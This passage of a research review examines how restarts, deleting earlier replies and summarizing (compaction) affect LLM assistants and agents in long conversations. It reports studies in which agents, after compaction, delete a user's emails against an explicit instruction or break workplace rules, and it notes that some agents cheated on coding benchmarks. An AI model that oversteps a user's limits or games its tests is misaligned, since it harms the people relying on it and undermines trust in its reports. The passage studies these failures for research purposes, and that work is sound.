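To save users the work of restating their requirements, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the confused model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking its answer to a new chat. But that model rereads its own replies while it writes, so its answer can carry over the old errors. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested a similar arrangement by letting the analyzer see the assistant's replies while it wrote the specification. On two of three tasks, accuracy was lower than when the conversation was left alone, and telling the analyzer to rely only on the user's requirements did not close the gap. Users are therefore probably better off copying their own messages into the new chat and asking for the consolidation there.

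A restart is riskier for agents, because the record of what they have done is in the assistant's turns. The same paper tested customer service tasks for a telephone company, which require a model to look up and change records. Every model scored 0% when all the assistant's turns were removed. The default version of the automatic restart scored 7 to 12 points below the unedited conversation, although with only three runs the difference could be chance.

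A new chat may still contain old material, because some assistants save notes about the user or draw on past chats. Khadangi and colleagues suggest that such memory could let the effect they measured build up over days or weeks, but they didn't test this. To get a clean restart in such a product, the user also has to switch the memory off.

A restart also can't remove a cause that the user brings back. If someone in distress opens a new chat and keeps writing in the same way, the assistant's character may well shift again, since Lu and colleagues found that this character depends heavily on the user's latest message. Automatic restarts by ERGO and the analyzer build the new prompt from what the user has written, so they could copy a user's false claim, like the one in Shnaidman's experiment, into the new conversation.

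## Which earlier replies should be deleted or rewritten?

If the user's next request refers to an earlier reply, that reply should stay in the history in full. Most other replies can be cut to a one-sentence summary without making the next answer worse, and it is usually better to remove replies that contain outdated values or failed attempts. Telling these cases apart automatically is difficult. The evidence comes from everyday chats, coding, writing and agent tasks, and none of the experiments measured changes in an assistant's character.

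### Real conversations with parts of the history removed

Huang and colleagues tested reduced histories on 350 real chats of five to ten exchanges. They took 200 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from ShareLM, which pools people's chats with several assistants. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) answered every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each reduced version. GPT-5 compared each pair of answers and chose the better one, or a tie, for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers also judged 80 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

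The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced history as with the full one.

| What the model reads | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange and the new message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
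| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

A reduced history counted as working "about as well" as the full history if their confidence intervals overlapped or were at most 10 percentage points apart, so it could pass even when the model did measurably worse with it. Still, the summaries often beat the full history, and they shortened the typical answer by about a quarter.

In one conversation that suggests why, the user first asked for a function that splits a table of texts into segments, and the reply ran to 36,000 characters. Three turns later, the user asked for a different function that works on a single text. With the full history, the model reused the old code and never wrote the new function, but it did write it when given one-sentence summaries instead.

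The old replies in this experiment came from the logs, so GPT-5.2 was reading answers by GPT-4 and other assistants. The results therefore show the effect of earlier replies in general, and only partly the effect of a model's own. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, without the summaries, using each model's own replies. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-20B did about as well or slightly better when placeholders replaced their replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers when they could see their replies.

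The benefit of old replies depended on the request. GPT-5 sorted the user messages into three groups:

- 36.4% were self-contained requests.
- 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example".
- 33.1% were follow-ups without specific feedback, such as "Reflect on your response".

Deleting the replies made little difference on self-contained requests for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. On both kinds of follow-up, answers written without the old replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. So seeing the reply that the user was commenting on usually helped, even when the feedback was specific.

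Keeping only the last exchange worked surprisingly well, even though about 60% of user messages referred to something older. The latest reply may often include what matters from earlier ones.

### How often old replies do harm

To measure context pollution, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 WildChat conversations and flag those that an earlier reply had clearly harmed. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 of the conversations (39.3%). The researchers checked some of the flagged cases by hand. Their breakdown of the flagged replies by type adds up to 103, not 104. The examples in the table come from several models.

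| Type of pollution | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Following an earlier reply instead of the new instruction | 39 | The user asks the model to reflect on its Python tutorial, and it writes the tutorial again |
| Reusing wrong code | 30 | The user corrects the code, and the model fixes the function names but keeps import paths it had invented |
| Repeating a false claim | 27 | The model lists *The Bell Jar* as a novel with a child narrator, then repeats this in an abstract |
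| Repeating a pattern of reasoning or style | 6 | A reasoning trace with about 30 points that start with "Also" leads to one with more than 50 |
| Misapplying an earlier formula | 1 | The model reuses a formula but reverses the meaning of one of its symbols |

Only six of the flagged replies fall under style and reasoning habits, and no category covers character or values. These rates therefore measure the quality of work and provide almost no evidence about persona drift.

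The t-SNE case from the first section shows how hard carryover can be to judge. GPT-5.2 had copied the Jaccard distance, which compares two items by how many features they share, from its UMAP code and had added a comment that this suits binary data. When placeholders replaced its old replies, it used the default distance. GPT-5 scored the Jaccard answer 3 out of 10 and the default answer 8.

Huang and colleagues call the Jaccard setting a bug, saying that the t-SNE solver in the programming library scikit-learn is incompatible with Jaccard distance, but this is doubtful. Scikit-learn's t-SNE function lets the programmer choose the distance measure, and Jaccard is a common choice for binary data, so the code may well run. If it does, the model kept a sensible setting, and the judge mistook useful continuity for pollution. The invented import paths are a clearer example of pollution, because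 the user had just supplied the correct code.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the length of the history could explain the errors. They took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, using random Python code for the code category and Wikipedia passages for the others. GPT-5.2 then answered the same user messages again, and Haiku flagged none of the new answers. One answer apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in the earlier replies.

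The paper reports no control in which GPT-5.2 answers again with its history unchanged. Some of the 96 replies would probably have come out clean on a second try anyway, so we can't tell from this test how many errors the old replies caused. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a count of zero, because Haiku flagged 14.3% of all replies, and even a random set of 96 would contain about 14 flagged ones.

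A bigger weakness is that the result was almost inevitable. Haiku was looking for harm from earlier replies, and a random encyclopedia passage contains almost nothing that an answer about code could wrongly reuse. The result still shows that these errors need meaningful earlier replies and don't come from length alone. But because Haiku checked the new answers only for pollution, the test doesn't show whether they were good.

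### When old replies help

Good replies can also make a user's requirements easier for a model to follow. Ye and colleagues tested this with 17 model configurations on three of the six kinds of task in their Chinese benchmark. They kept the user's messages the same and included either the model's own earlier replies, replies written by GPT-5.5, or no replies. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Task | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
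|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a fact the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keep track of values the user revises | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until certain conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

On the memory tasks, GPT-5.5's replies raised scores by 9 points over the models' own replies and by 12 points over no replies. Ye and colleagues attribute this to strong replies turning a passing remark into an explicit condition. When the cat owner first mentions the cat, for example, a good assistant might add that any plants should be safe for pets, and that condition is easier to find later than the remark. This explanation fits their examples, but they didn't test it directly, for instance by deleting only the sentences that restate the condition.

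On the tasks with revised values, deleting the models' own replies helped almost as much as replacing them with GPT-5.5's. Fourteen of the 17 configurations scored higher without their replies, and the other three stayed within half a point. The damage seems to come from replies that repeat outdated values, since GPT-5.5's replies did no harm.

The results on the memory tasks don't support a single rule for all models. Eight configurations did better without their own earlier replies, and nine did worse. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 21 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 18.

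These results come from one run and one judge model, so the figures for individual models are rough. The paper's overall average for GPT-5.5's replies, 68.0, also doesn't match the three scores above, which average 61.5.

### Clearing old turns on a schedule

Replies can be deleted regardless of what they contain. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, propose clipping, which deletes old rounds at regular intervals. A round is one message from the agent's environment and the model's reply to it. When the history reaches *H* rounds, the software keeps only the latest *L* and lets the history grow again. With *H* = 12 and *L* = 1, the history repeatedly grows from one round to eleven, then drops back to one.

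The idea came from studying attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Wan and colleagues found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a reply, it puts extra weight on tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies. They call this conversational inertia and link it to copying. Total attention to earlier replies grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same. The pattern is consistent with self-conditioning, but attention weights alone don't prove that copying causes the failures.

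They compared clipping with keeping the full history and with a sliding window that always keeps the last six rounds. The table gives average scores across eight simulated environments, including mazes, online shopping and household chores.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

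Clipping beat the full history by 6.5 to 14.5 points, although its advantage over the sliding window was small for Llama. Adding a summary of the cleared rounds did not improve on clipping for any of the three models. Wan and colleagues also train models to resist the copying pattern, but these scores come from models without that training.

Old rounds sometimes matter, though the averages don't show it. GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history on household chores (62.0 against 54.5 with clipping) and shopping (45.5 against 39.8). An agent doing chores may need to remember where it saw an object many steps earlier.

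The best number of rounds to keep also depends on the task. In the eight environments, keeping one round after each cut worked better for Qwen than keeping six (68.9 against 62.1). On BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require long web searches, keeping six rounds scored 29.3 and keeping none scored 25.0. The standard errors are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the BrowseComp difference is only suggestive.

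Clipping removes the environment's messages along with the model's replies, so the gains can't all count as evidence of self-conditioning. In a chat, it would also delete the user's requirements. A safer version for chats would clear only the model's replies and keep every user message, but Wan and colleagues tested agents and removed both kinds of message together.

### Rewriting the user's messages

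Liu and colleagues think models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misread the user's intentions. In their method, a separate model, called a mediator, rewrites the user's messages before the assistant answers.

Rewriting a user's follow-up as a self-contained request could make it safer to delete earlier replies, since models answer such requests well without them. For example, if a mediator turned "Use TSNE instead" into "Write a function that plots a t-SNE reduction of the data table", the assistant would no longer need the UMAP code to understand the request.

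But the mediator can also misread the user. To interpret "the second one is not working", it has to read the list in the earlier reply, including any mistakes. The restart experiments showed that a model that reads the old replies while restating a request can do worse than no intervention. A mediator also can't supply a detail that the user hasn't given yet, such as the melting rate in the snowball problem.

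### A rule of thumb

Taken together, these results suggest keeping the user's messages by default and deciding about each reply according to what the next request needs.

| Next request | Example | What to keep besides the user's messages | What software has to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands on its own | A question on a new topic | Nothing, or one-sentence summaries | That the request does not point back to a reply |
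| Changes a requirement | A new price for a product | Replies without outdated values, or summaries | Which values the user has changed |
| Refers to a reply | "The second one is not working." | That reply in full, with summaries of the others | Which reply the user means |
| Reports a failed fix | "The program still gives the wrong number." | The last version that worked | Which version worked |

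The user's messages are kept in the first row because a request can look self-contained when it isn't. "Recommend some flowers for the living room" makes sense without any history, but the right answer depends on the cat. Software that deleted the whole conversation at that point would delete the user's only mention of the cat.

Failed fixes are the hardest case, because the user refers to the replies that are causing the trouble. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a program to keep a population of ten, and the model's three fixes produced two, eight and then two again. The user eventually asked for a summary to take to a new chat. Deleting every reply would have removed the program. Deleting only the three fixes and keeping the version from before them would probably have been better, though nobody tested this.

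Agents need another exception, because deleting a mistake that has already changed a file or record can leave the model unaware of the change. Pakhomov and colleagues' results support keeping the mistake and adding a correction.

#### What a detector can and can't do

Some follow-ups are easy to recognize. Huang and colleagues told their annotating models to look for pronouns such as "it", phrases such as "the second one", and fragments such as "Really?" that only make sense as responses. Finding the reply they refer to is harder. One task in Ye and colleagues' benchmark ends with a question like "Does it still go that way?", where "it" refers to a rule from about a dozen turns earlier but could be mistaken for a similar, more recent topic. The best model scored 78.0 out of 100 on these tasks, and 12 of the 22 configurations scored below 50. Ye and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so everyday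 references are probably easier.

Finding the faulty reply is even harder. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a reply's position in the conversation hardly predicted whether replacing it would help.

Huang and colleagues built a simple detector that either keeps the full history or replaces all the model's earlier replies with placeholders. For each user message, it estimates the probability *p* that GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history. It then subtracts a length penalty, λ × *l*, where *l* is the length of the old replies relative to the average. The replies stay if the result is at least a threshold τ. With invented values of λ = 0.1, τ = 0.4 and *p* = 0.45, old replies a quarter of the average length would score 0.425 and stay, while replies of average length would score 0.35 and be replaced.

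On GPT-5.2, the detector kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens, so it saved few tokens and did not improve quality. Its predictions were weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. Noise may be part of the problem, because the detector learned from single verdicts on single pairs of answers.

If losing a reply the model needs does as much harm as context pollution, and keeping the replies pollutes 14.3% of answers, then a detector should delete them only when the chance that the model needs them is below roughly 14.3%. The threshold should be higher if pollution is worse because users are less likely to notice it. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary makes a wrong deletion less harmful, because software could use the summary to fetch the full text when a request refers to that reply.

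Recognizing a change of topic and dropping old turns afterward are separate skills. In the topic-change tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4o was as good as o3 at dropping old turns in question-and-answer conversations, but its F1 score for recognizing the changes was 0.70, compared with 0.97 for o3. Gemma 3 12B listed old turns at 78% of the changes, sometimes even when it had recognized the change. The measure of leftover context covers only topic changes, so it doesn't penalize a model for discarding useful turns at other times.

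Users can make the job easier by announcing a change of topic. When Sinha and colleagues added a short phrase to signal the change, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score in casual chats rose from 0.55 to 0.77, and o3 still listed old turns at only 18% of changes, down from 31%.

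## What does summarizing the history save, and what does it lose?

Summarizing lets a model keep working after its context window fills up. Coding agents, which save their work in files, often do about as well afterwards. Summaries tend to leave out instructions about how to do the work, such as a request to ask before deleting anything. Almost all the evidence comes from agents carrying out tasks. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model that has already gone wrong writes its mistakes into the summary.

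### How compaction works

A coding agent runs inside a program that sends the model its context and carries out the actions the model chooses. The program starts a compaction when the number of tokens in the context passes a threshold. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), this threshold is typically 90% to 95% of the context window.

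The program then has a model write a summary, usually the same model that has been doing the work. Anthropic's standard prompt, reproduced in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requests anything that would help continue the task and doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 prompts from widely used agent systems. Most request decisions or next steps, so the summarizer has to plan as well as record.

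Next, the program replaces the history. In OpenCode, the open-source coding agent that Salle and colleagues studied, the new context holds the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The user's original request is gone unless the summary restates it. OpenClaw can keep some messages from the beginning and end of the conversation word for word. Files on disk remain in either case because they were never part of the context. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the old summary and whatever has happened since.

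Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they cover. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The summaries grew only from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000, so their length fell from 48% of the history's to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. Repeated summaries of the same history differed, and the variation generally increased with the history's length.

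Summaries lose exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to rules first, according to Zahn and Chana (2026) in *Facts as First Class Objects*.

### An instruction that disappears

Suppose a user asks an agent to look for duplicates among 4,000 photos and adds, "do not delete anything yet". After 2,500 photos the context is full, and the model writes this summary:

- Goal: clear duplicate photos to free up space
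- Progress: checked 2,500 of 4,000 photos, found 310 duplicates
- Next step: check the remaining 1,500 and clear the duplicates

The summary's numbers are right and its plan looks sensible, but it omits the instruction not to delete anything and changes "look for" to "clear". When the user types "continue", the agent deletes the photos. *Slipstream* (2026) distinguishes omission errors, where a summary drops information the agent needs, from commission errors, where it adds or changes something without support in the history. Here, the missing instruction is an omission error and the change to "clear" is a commission error.

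Wang and colleagues tested a similar case, prompted by a report that an agent had started deleting a user's emails after a compaction. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction. A scripted user then told it to carry on, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions.

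The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

Restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In those sessions, the agent may have broken the instruction because the summary described deleting emails as the task, though the experiment can't confirm this.

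### How often instructions are lost

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions that leave the task unchanged but limit how the model may do it, such as using metric units or never sending emails on the user's behalf. They added each one to the first user message of 50 histories, giving 750 cases for each compaction method and type of history. The histories had about 100,000 tokens and came from everyday chats, agents using tools, and web research. GPT-5.4 judged whether each instruction was still present after compaction, and it agreed with a human annotator on all 50 cases they compared.

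On average, only 17% of the instructions survived, but this figure combines very different methods. A quarter of the results come from two methods that don't write a summary, and those kept almost none of the instructions. Summaries by three open models kept about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% in a smaller test with longer histories. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research histories and 7% in the chats.

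The chats are also the least realistic histories, because each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A real user's instruction usually has more to do with the work that follows. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 instructions that people wrote in GitHub issues, using the records of coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these instructions.

An instruction can lose influence even when it stays in the history. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b chose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. It chose correctly 65% of the time with the full history, 46% when the history contained no such instruction, and about 54% after compaction into a summary. Putting the instruction right after the summary raised this to 98%, much better than with the full history.

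This suggests storing the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the program attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, and the model then followed them 93% to 96% of the time. Adding a line about constraints to the summary prompt helped much less. In the chats, it raised the share of instructions that survived from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

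The extractor's test was fairly easy because most of the instructions began with "For the rest of this session", and the extractor looks for such lasting instructions. "Do not delete anything yet" is harder because it should stop applying when the user gives permission. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds to its list, so the ban would stay on the list after the user lifted it.

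### Rules the agent had been following

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Seven models each received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, did unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rule.

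Whether the agent broke the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. Three judge models reviewed 81 of the compacted sessions. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where a majority of the judges found it in the summary, but did so in 40% of the other 63. When Chen put the rule back into a summary that lacked it, the violation rate of one model, GLM-5.1, fell from 60% to zero.

Violations of rules that an organization might choose, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not destroying a production database, rose by 6. Training can help a model keep following a general norm after the text stating it is gone, but it can't supply one company's spending limit.

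Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, and how often they broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM-5.1's.

These rates come from deliberately severe compaction. When Chen cut the summary length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Real summaries are usually longer, but they also cover far more text. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

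Chen fixes this by storing the rule outside the history and reinserting it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. A rule in the system prompt was equally safe if the software left that prompt unchanged, but users usually give instructions in ordinary messages.

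### Why task scores can stay the same

Salle and colleagues gave four models much longer tasks, lasting hours: reproducing machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs from a working copy and its documentation (ProgramBench), and training small language models (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average.

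Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench with early compaction, scoring 0.38 at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted, so we can't learn much from its scores about the effect of compaction.

None of four alternatives clearly beat the default summary:

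- clearing old tool outputs as well as summarizing
- saving the full transcript to a file that the agent could consult
- removing old reasoning traces before summarizing
- having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary

With Haiku's summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench, while Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before. With the transcript saved, GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Each condition had three papers and two runs per paper, so PaperBench could easily miss a moderate benefit from any of these methods.

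Summaries also lose instructions, which the scores don't show. The ProgramBench instructions forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. The first summary was missing about one of these three rules on average, even though OpenCode's prompt tells the model to include constraints that should persist. By the tenth summary, about two were missing. Part of this increase is probably due to which models reached a tenth summary, since the GPT models compacted more often than Opus 4.6 and also dropped more rules per summary.

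An agent that forgets a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Some agents cheated in these runs, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they began.

Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions, all given by real users before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The code shows which features are finished, but not that the user wanted to review each step.

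In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the role of files more directly. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each task, and had one of twelve models summarize the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, limited to the number of actions its original run had needed from that point. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

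| Point of compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding with the files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 25% of the work | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| After 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| After 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Summarizing the history late hurt search agents, because the evidence they had found existed only in their context. Coding agents could read their unfinished program instead, and after a quarter of the work, the summary didn't help them beyond what the files provided.

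The limit on actions makes this test stricter than the one by Salle and colleagues, whose agents had hours to reread files and redo lost work. Some agents might have exceeded the limit even with their full history, so the drop from 100% probably overstates how much compaction hurts performance.

The results of these studies look contradictory only if they all measure the same thing.

| Study | What could be lost | Result after compaction |
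|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An instruction at the start of a very long history | 17% kept on average |
| Chen | A workplace rule | Agents broke it in 30% of cases, up from 0% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Users' instructions about coding work | 81% kept |
| Salle and colleagues, benchmarks | Progress on tasks lasting hours | Little change in scores for two of the four models |
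| Chen and colleagues | Progress on tasks the agent had solved before | 57% completed under a strict limit on actions |

A summary focused on finishing the task can keep the goal, the file names and the next step but omit a ban on using the internet. Omitting the ban won't lower the benchmark score, because the tests check only whether the program works. The score might even rise if the agent then downloads the original program.

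The 17% and 81% differ partly because Wang and colleagues planted instructions that were often unrelated to the surrounding work, whereas real users' instructions mostly concerned the current task. The studies also used different models and prompts. Neither figure tells us how often summaries keep instructions in general, but in both studies instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

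### Hiding old tool outputs instead

An agent's history also contains tool outputs, such as file contents and test results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared summarizing the history with masking, which replaces older tool outputs with a short placeholder. The comparison used five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

In a study by JetBrains Research (2025), masking was the cheapest option throughout and solved about as many bugs as summarizing. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% with masking and 53.8% with summaries. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% with masking and 36.0% with summaries. When it reasoned first, it solved five percentage points more with masking than with summaries. JetBrains Research also reports significant savings from a hybrid of the two methods.

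Salle and colleagues point out that these runs were much shorter than theirs and that both methods kept the original task prompt, so the agent couldn't lose its rules. Masking also needs no summarizer, so no summary can change "look for" to "clear".

Masking does little about self-conditioning, however, because the model's own replies stay in the context. If an agent has misread a test result, masking hides the result but leaves the misreading in the context. The agent can rerun the test, but only if it has a reason to doubt its reading. The clipping method from the previous section removes old replies and tool outputs together, so it avoids keeping a misreading without the result it was based on.

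### When the summarizer has already gone wrong

Suppose the agent in the photo example had decided early on that two photos with the same file name are duplicates. It later opened three such pairs and found different pictures, but kept the rule. The summary "Found 310 duplicates" keeps the conclusion and drops the three exceptions. Before the compaction, a doubtful user could have asked the agent to recheck its results against the evidence in its history, but afterwards the agent has only the count.

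*Slipstream* describes summarizing the history as an irreversible handoff. The agent's later steps are based on the summary, so they will agree with it even when it is wrong and can't serve as an independent check. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, since each mistake can influence the next summary.

No one appears to have directly tested whether drift survives compaction in this way. A test would need conversations in which the model had already drifted, and compare the model's own summary with one written by a model that had not seen its replies. The closest evidence from summaries is about errors that arise during summarizing.

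Min and Chen studied 90 tasks in simulated apps, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summarizer. They traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and three contradicted a tool output. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

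This analysis covers only failures. About two-thirds of all the to-do entries had no support in the tool outputs or the previous summary, so successful runs must often have followed such entries too. Entries that correctly restated the user's request also counted as unsupported unless a tool output or the previous summary contained the same information.

Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and plans reappeared in the next summary. This is some evidence against the idea that one bad conclusion passes from summary to summary, although a mistake can change the agent's actions before it disappears.

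Min and Chen's remedy uses a separate judge model to delete unsupported entries after each compaction. It increased the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The remedy might not stop inherited drift, because the judge accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false claim that gets through once counts as supported the next time.

In CompAct-Bench, some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agents that read them tended to stop too early. This resembles the photo example, but a different model wrote most of the summaries, and the histories came from successful runs. Summarizing can therefore create false certainty even when the work was going well.

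The restart test in which the analyzer did worse after seeing the assistant's replies comes closer. The analyzer could copy old errors, as a summarizer could, but it was writing a specification for a fresh start, not a summary of work in progress.

None of these studies measured character or tone. A summary in plain notes might reduce drift in style, because it removes most of the wording that a model could imitate. But it could also preserve a change in behaviour by recording the change as agreed, for example by noting that the user wants blunt answers and no warnings.

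Until someone tests this, the safer design is to keep the user's messages word for word and summarize only the model's replies and the tool outputs. Huang and colleagues did this with one-sentence summaries, though only in short chats. For longer work, a model that hasn't read the earlier replies could write the summary from the user's messages and the tool outputs. That summary would miss the reasons for earlier decisions, and Salle and colleagues' results with Haiku suggest that changing the summarizer can itself lower the quality of the work.

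## Does reasoning before answering stop a model from repeating its own mistakes?

Reasoning before answering can stop wrong answers in the history from causing new mistakes, but the evidence comes from one simple addition task and one family of models. When users reveal a task piece by piece, reasoning models lose about as much accuracy as other models, probably because a model can redo a calculation more easily than it can notice that it misunderstood the request. These experiments measured task errors and did not test whether reasoning keeps a model's character steady.

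### Adding with wrong totals in the history

In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation. When models answered directly, even the largest became less accurate as the share of wrong totals rose. The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, which writes a reasoning trace before each answer. With this mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of the earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

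Telling a model to reason was not enough to stop it from repeating mistakes. Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma 3 models to think step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They also wrote worked steps into the planted history, so that each wrong total came with reasoning. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in that history rose.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit either. In a separate test without planted errors, Gemma 3 12B answered each turn several times, using as many total tokens as step-by-step reasoning would, and the majority answer was taken as final. This improved accuracy only slightly. Voting removes random errors, so the answers probably shared most of their errors, either because the conversation history biased them all in the same way or because the step was too hard without reasoning.

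The result for reasoning before answering is weaker than it sounds. Under the task's scoring rule, a reply that adds correctly to a wrong total counts as correct, and a reply that returned to the true total would count as a mistake.

If the same rule applied in the thinking test, the Qwen3 models got their scores by building on the last wrong total. They made no new mistakes but didn't correct the old ones, so the total would still be wrong.

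### Training or deletion?

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right answer, which may weaken its habit of continuing a text in the most likely way. The second is that the software removes old reasoning traces from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh.

The Gemma models provide some evidence for the training explanation. When Sinha and colleagues removed the worked steps from the history, these models soon stopped reasoning and gave bare answers like the ones they could see, although the instruction to reason was still there. The Qwen3 models kept reasoning with only bare answers in view, so their training had made them less likely to copy at least the format of their earlier replies. This result doesn't show whether training also made them less likely to copy errors.

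Sinha and colleagues support the deletion explanation by noting that the traces did not refer back to the model's earlier answers. But a model trained to concentrate on the task might ignore old answers too. The observation also fits poorly with the scoring rule, since a model can't add to the last total without reading it. Perhaps the traces used the last total and ignored everything older, or perhaps the models recomputed the whole sum and this test was scored differently.

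Gemma 3 12B did better with fewer earlier turns in its context, but this is weak evidence about the effect of deleting reasoning traces, which removed only the Qwen3 models' old reasoning and left every wrong answer in context. Qwen3 models without thinking also had a history of answers without reasoning, and the errors in it did hurt their performance. So if deleting traces matters, it matters only in combination with fresh reasoning on each turn.

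Sinha and colleagues also asked models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the sum from the beginning. This helped the Gemma models in the early turns, but then the longer replies filled the context window and accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 models with thinking hardly improved, because they often made arithmetic errors while checking. Those errors make it less likely that they had been recomputing the whole sum all along.

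### How to separate the explanations

The Gemma and Qwen3 tests differ in three ways at once: the model family, the training, and whether old reasoning stayed in the history. A better experiment would change one of these at a time, with the same wrong totals in every version. The two explanations predict different results:

| Model | Old reasoning in the history | If training is the cause | If deletion is the cause |
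|---|---|---|---|
| With reinforcement learning | Dropped | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| With reinforcement learning | Kept, with errors | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Same model before reinforcement learning | Dropped | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |

Sinha and colleagues ran only the version in the first row, where the predictions agree.

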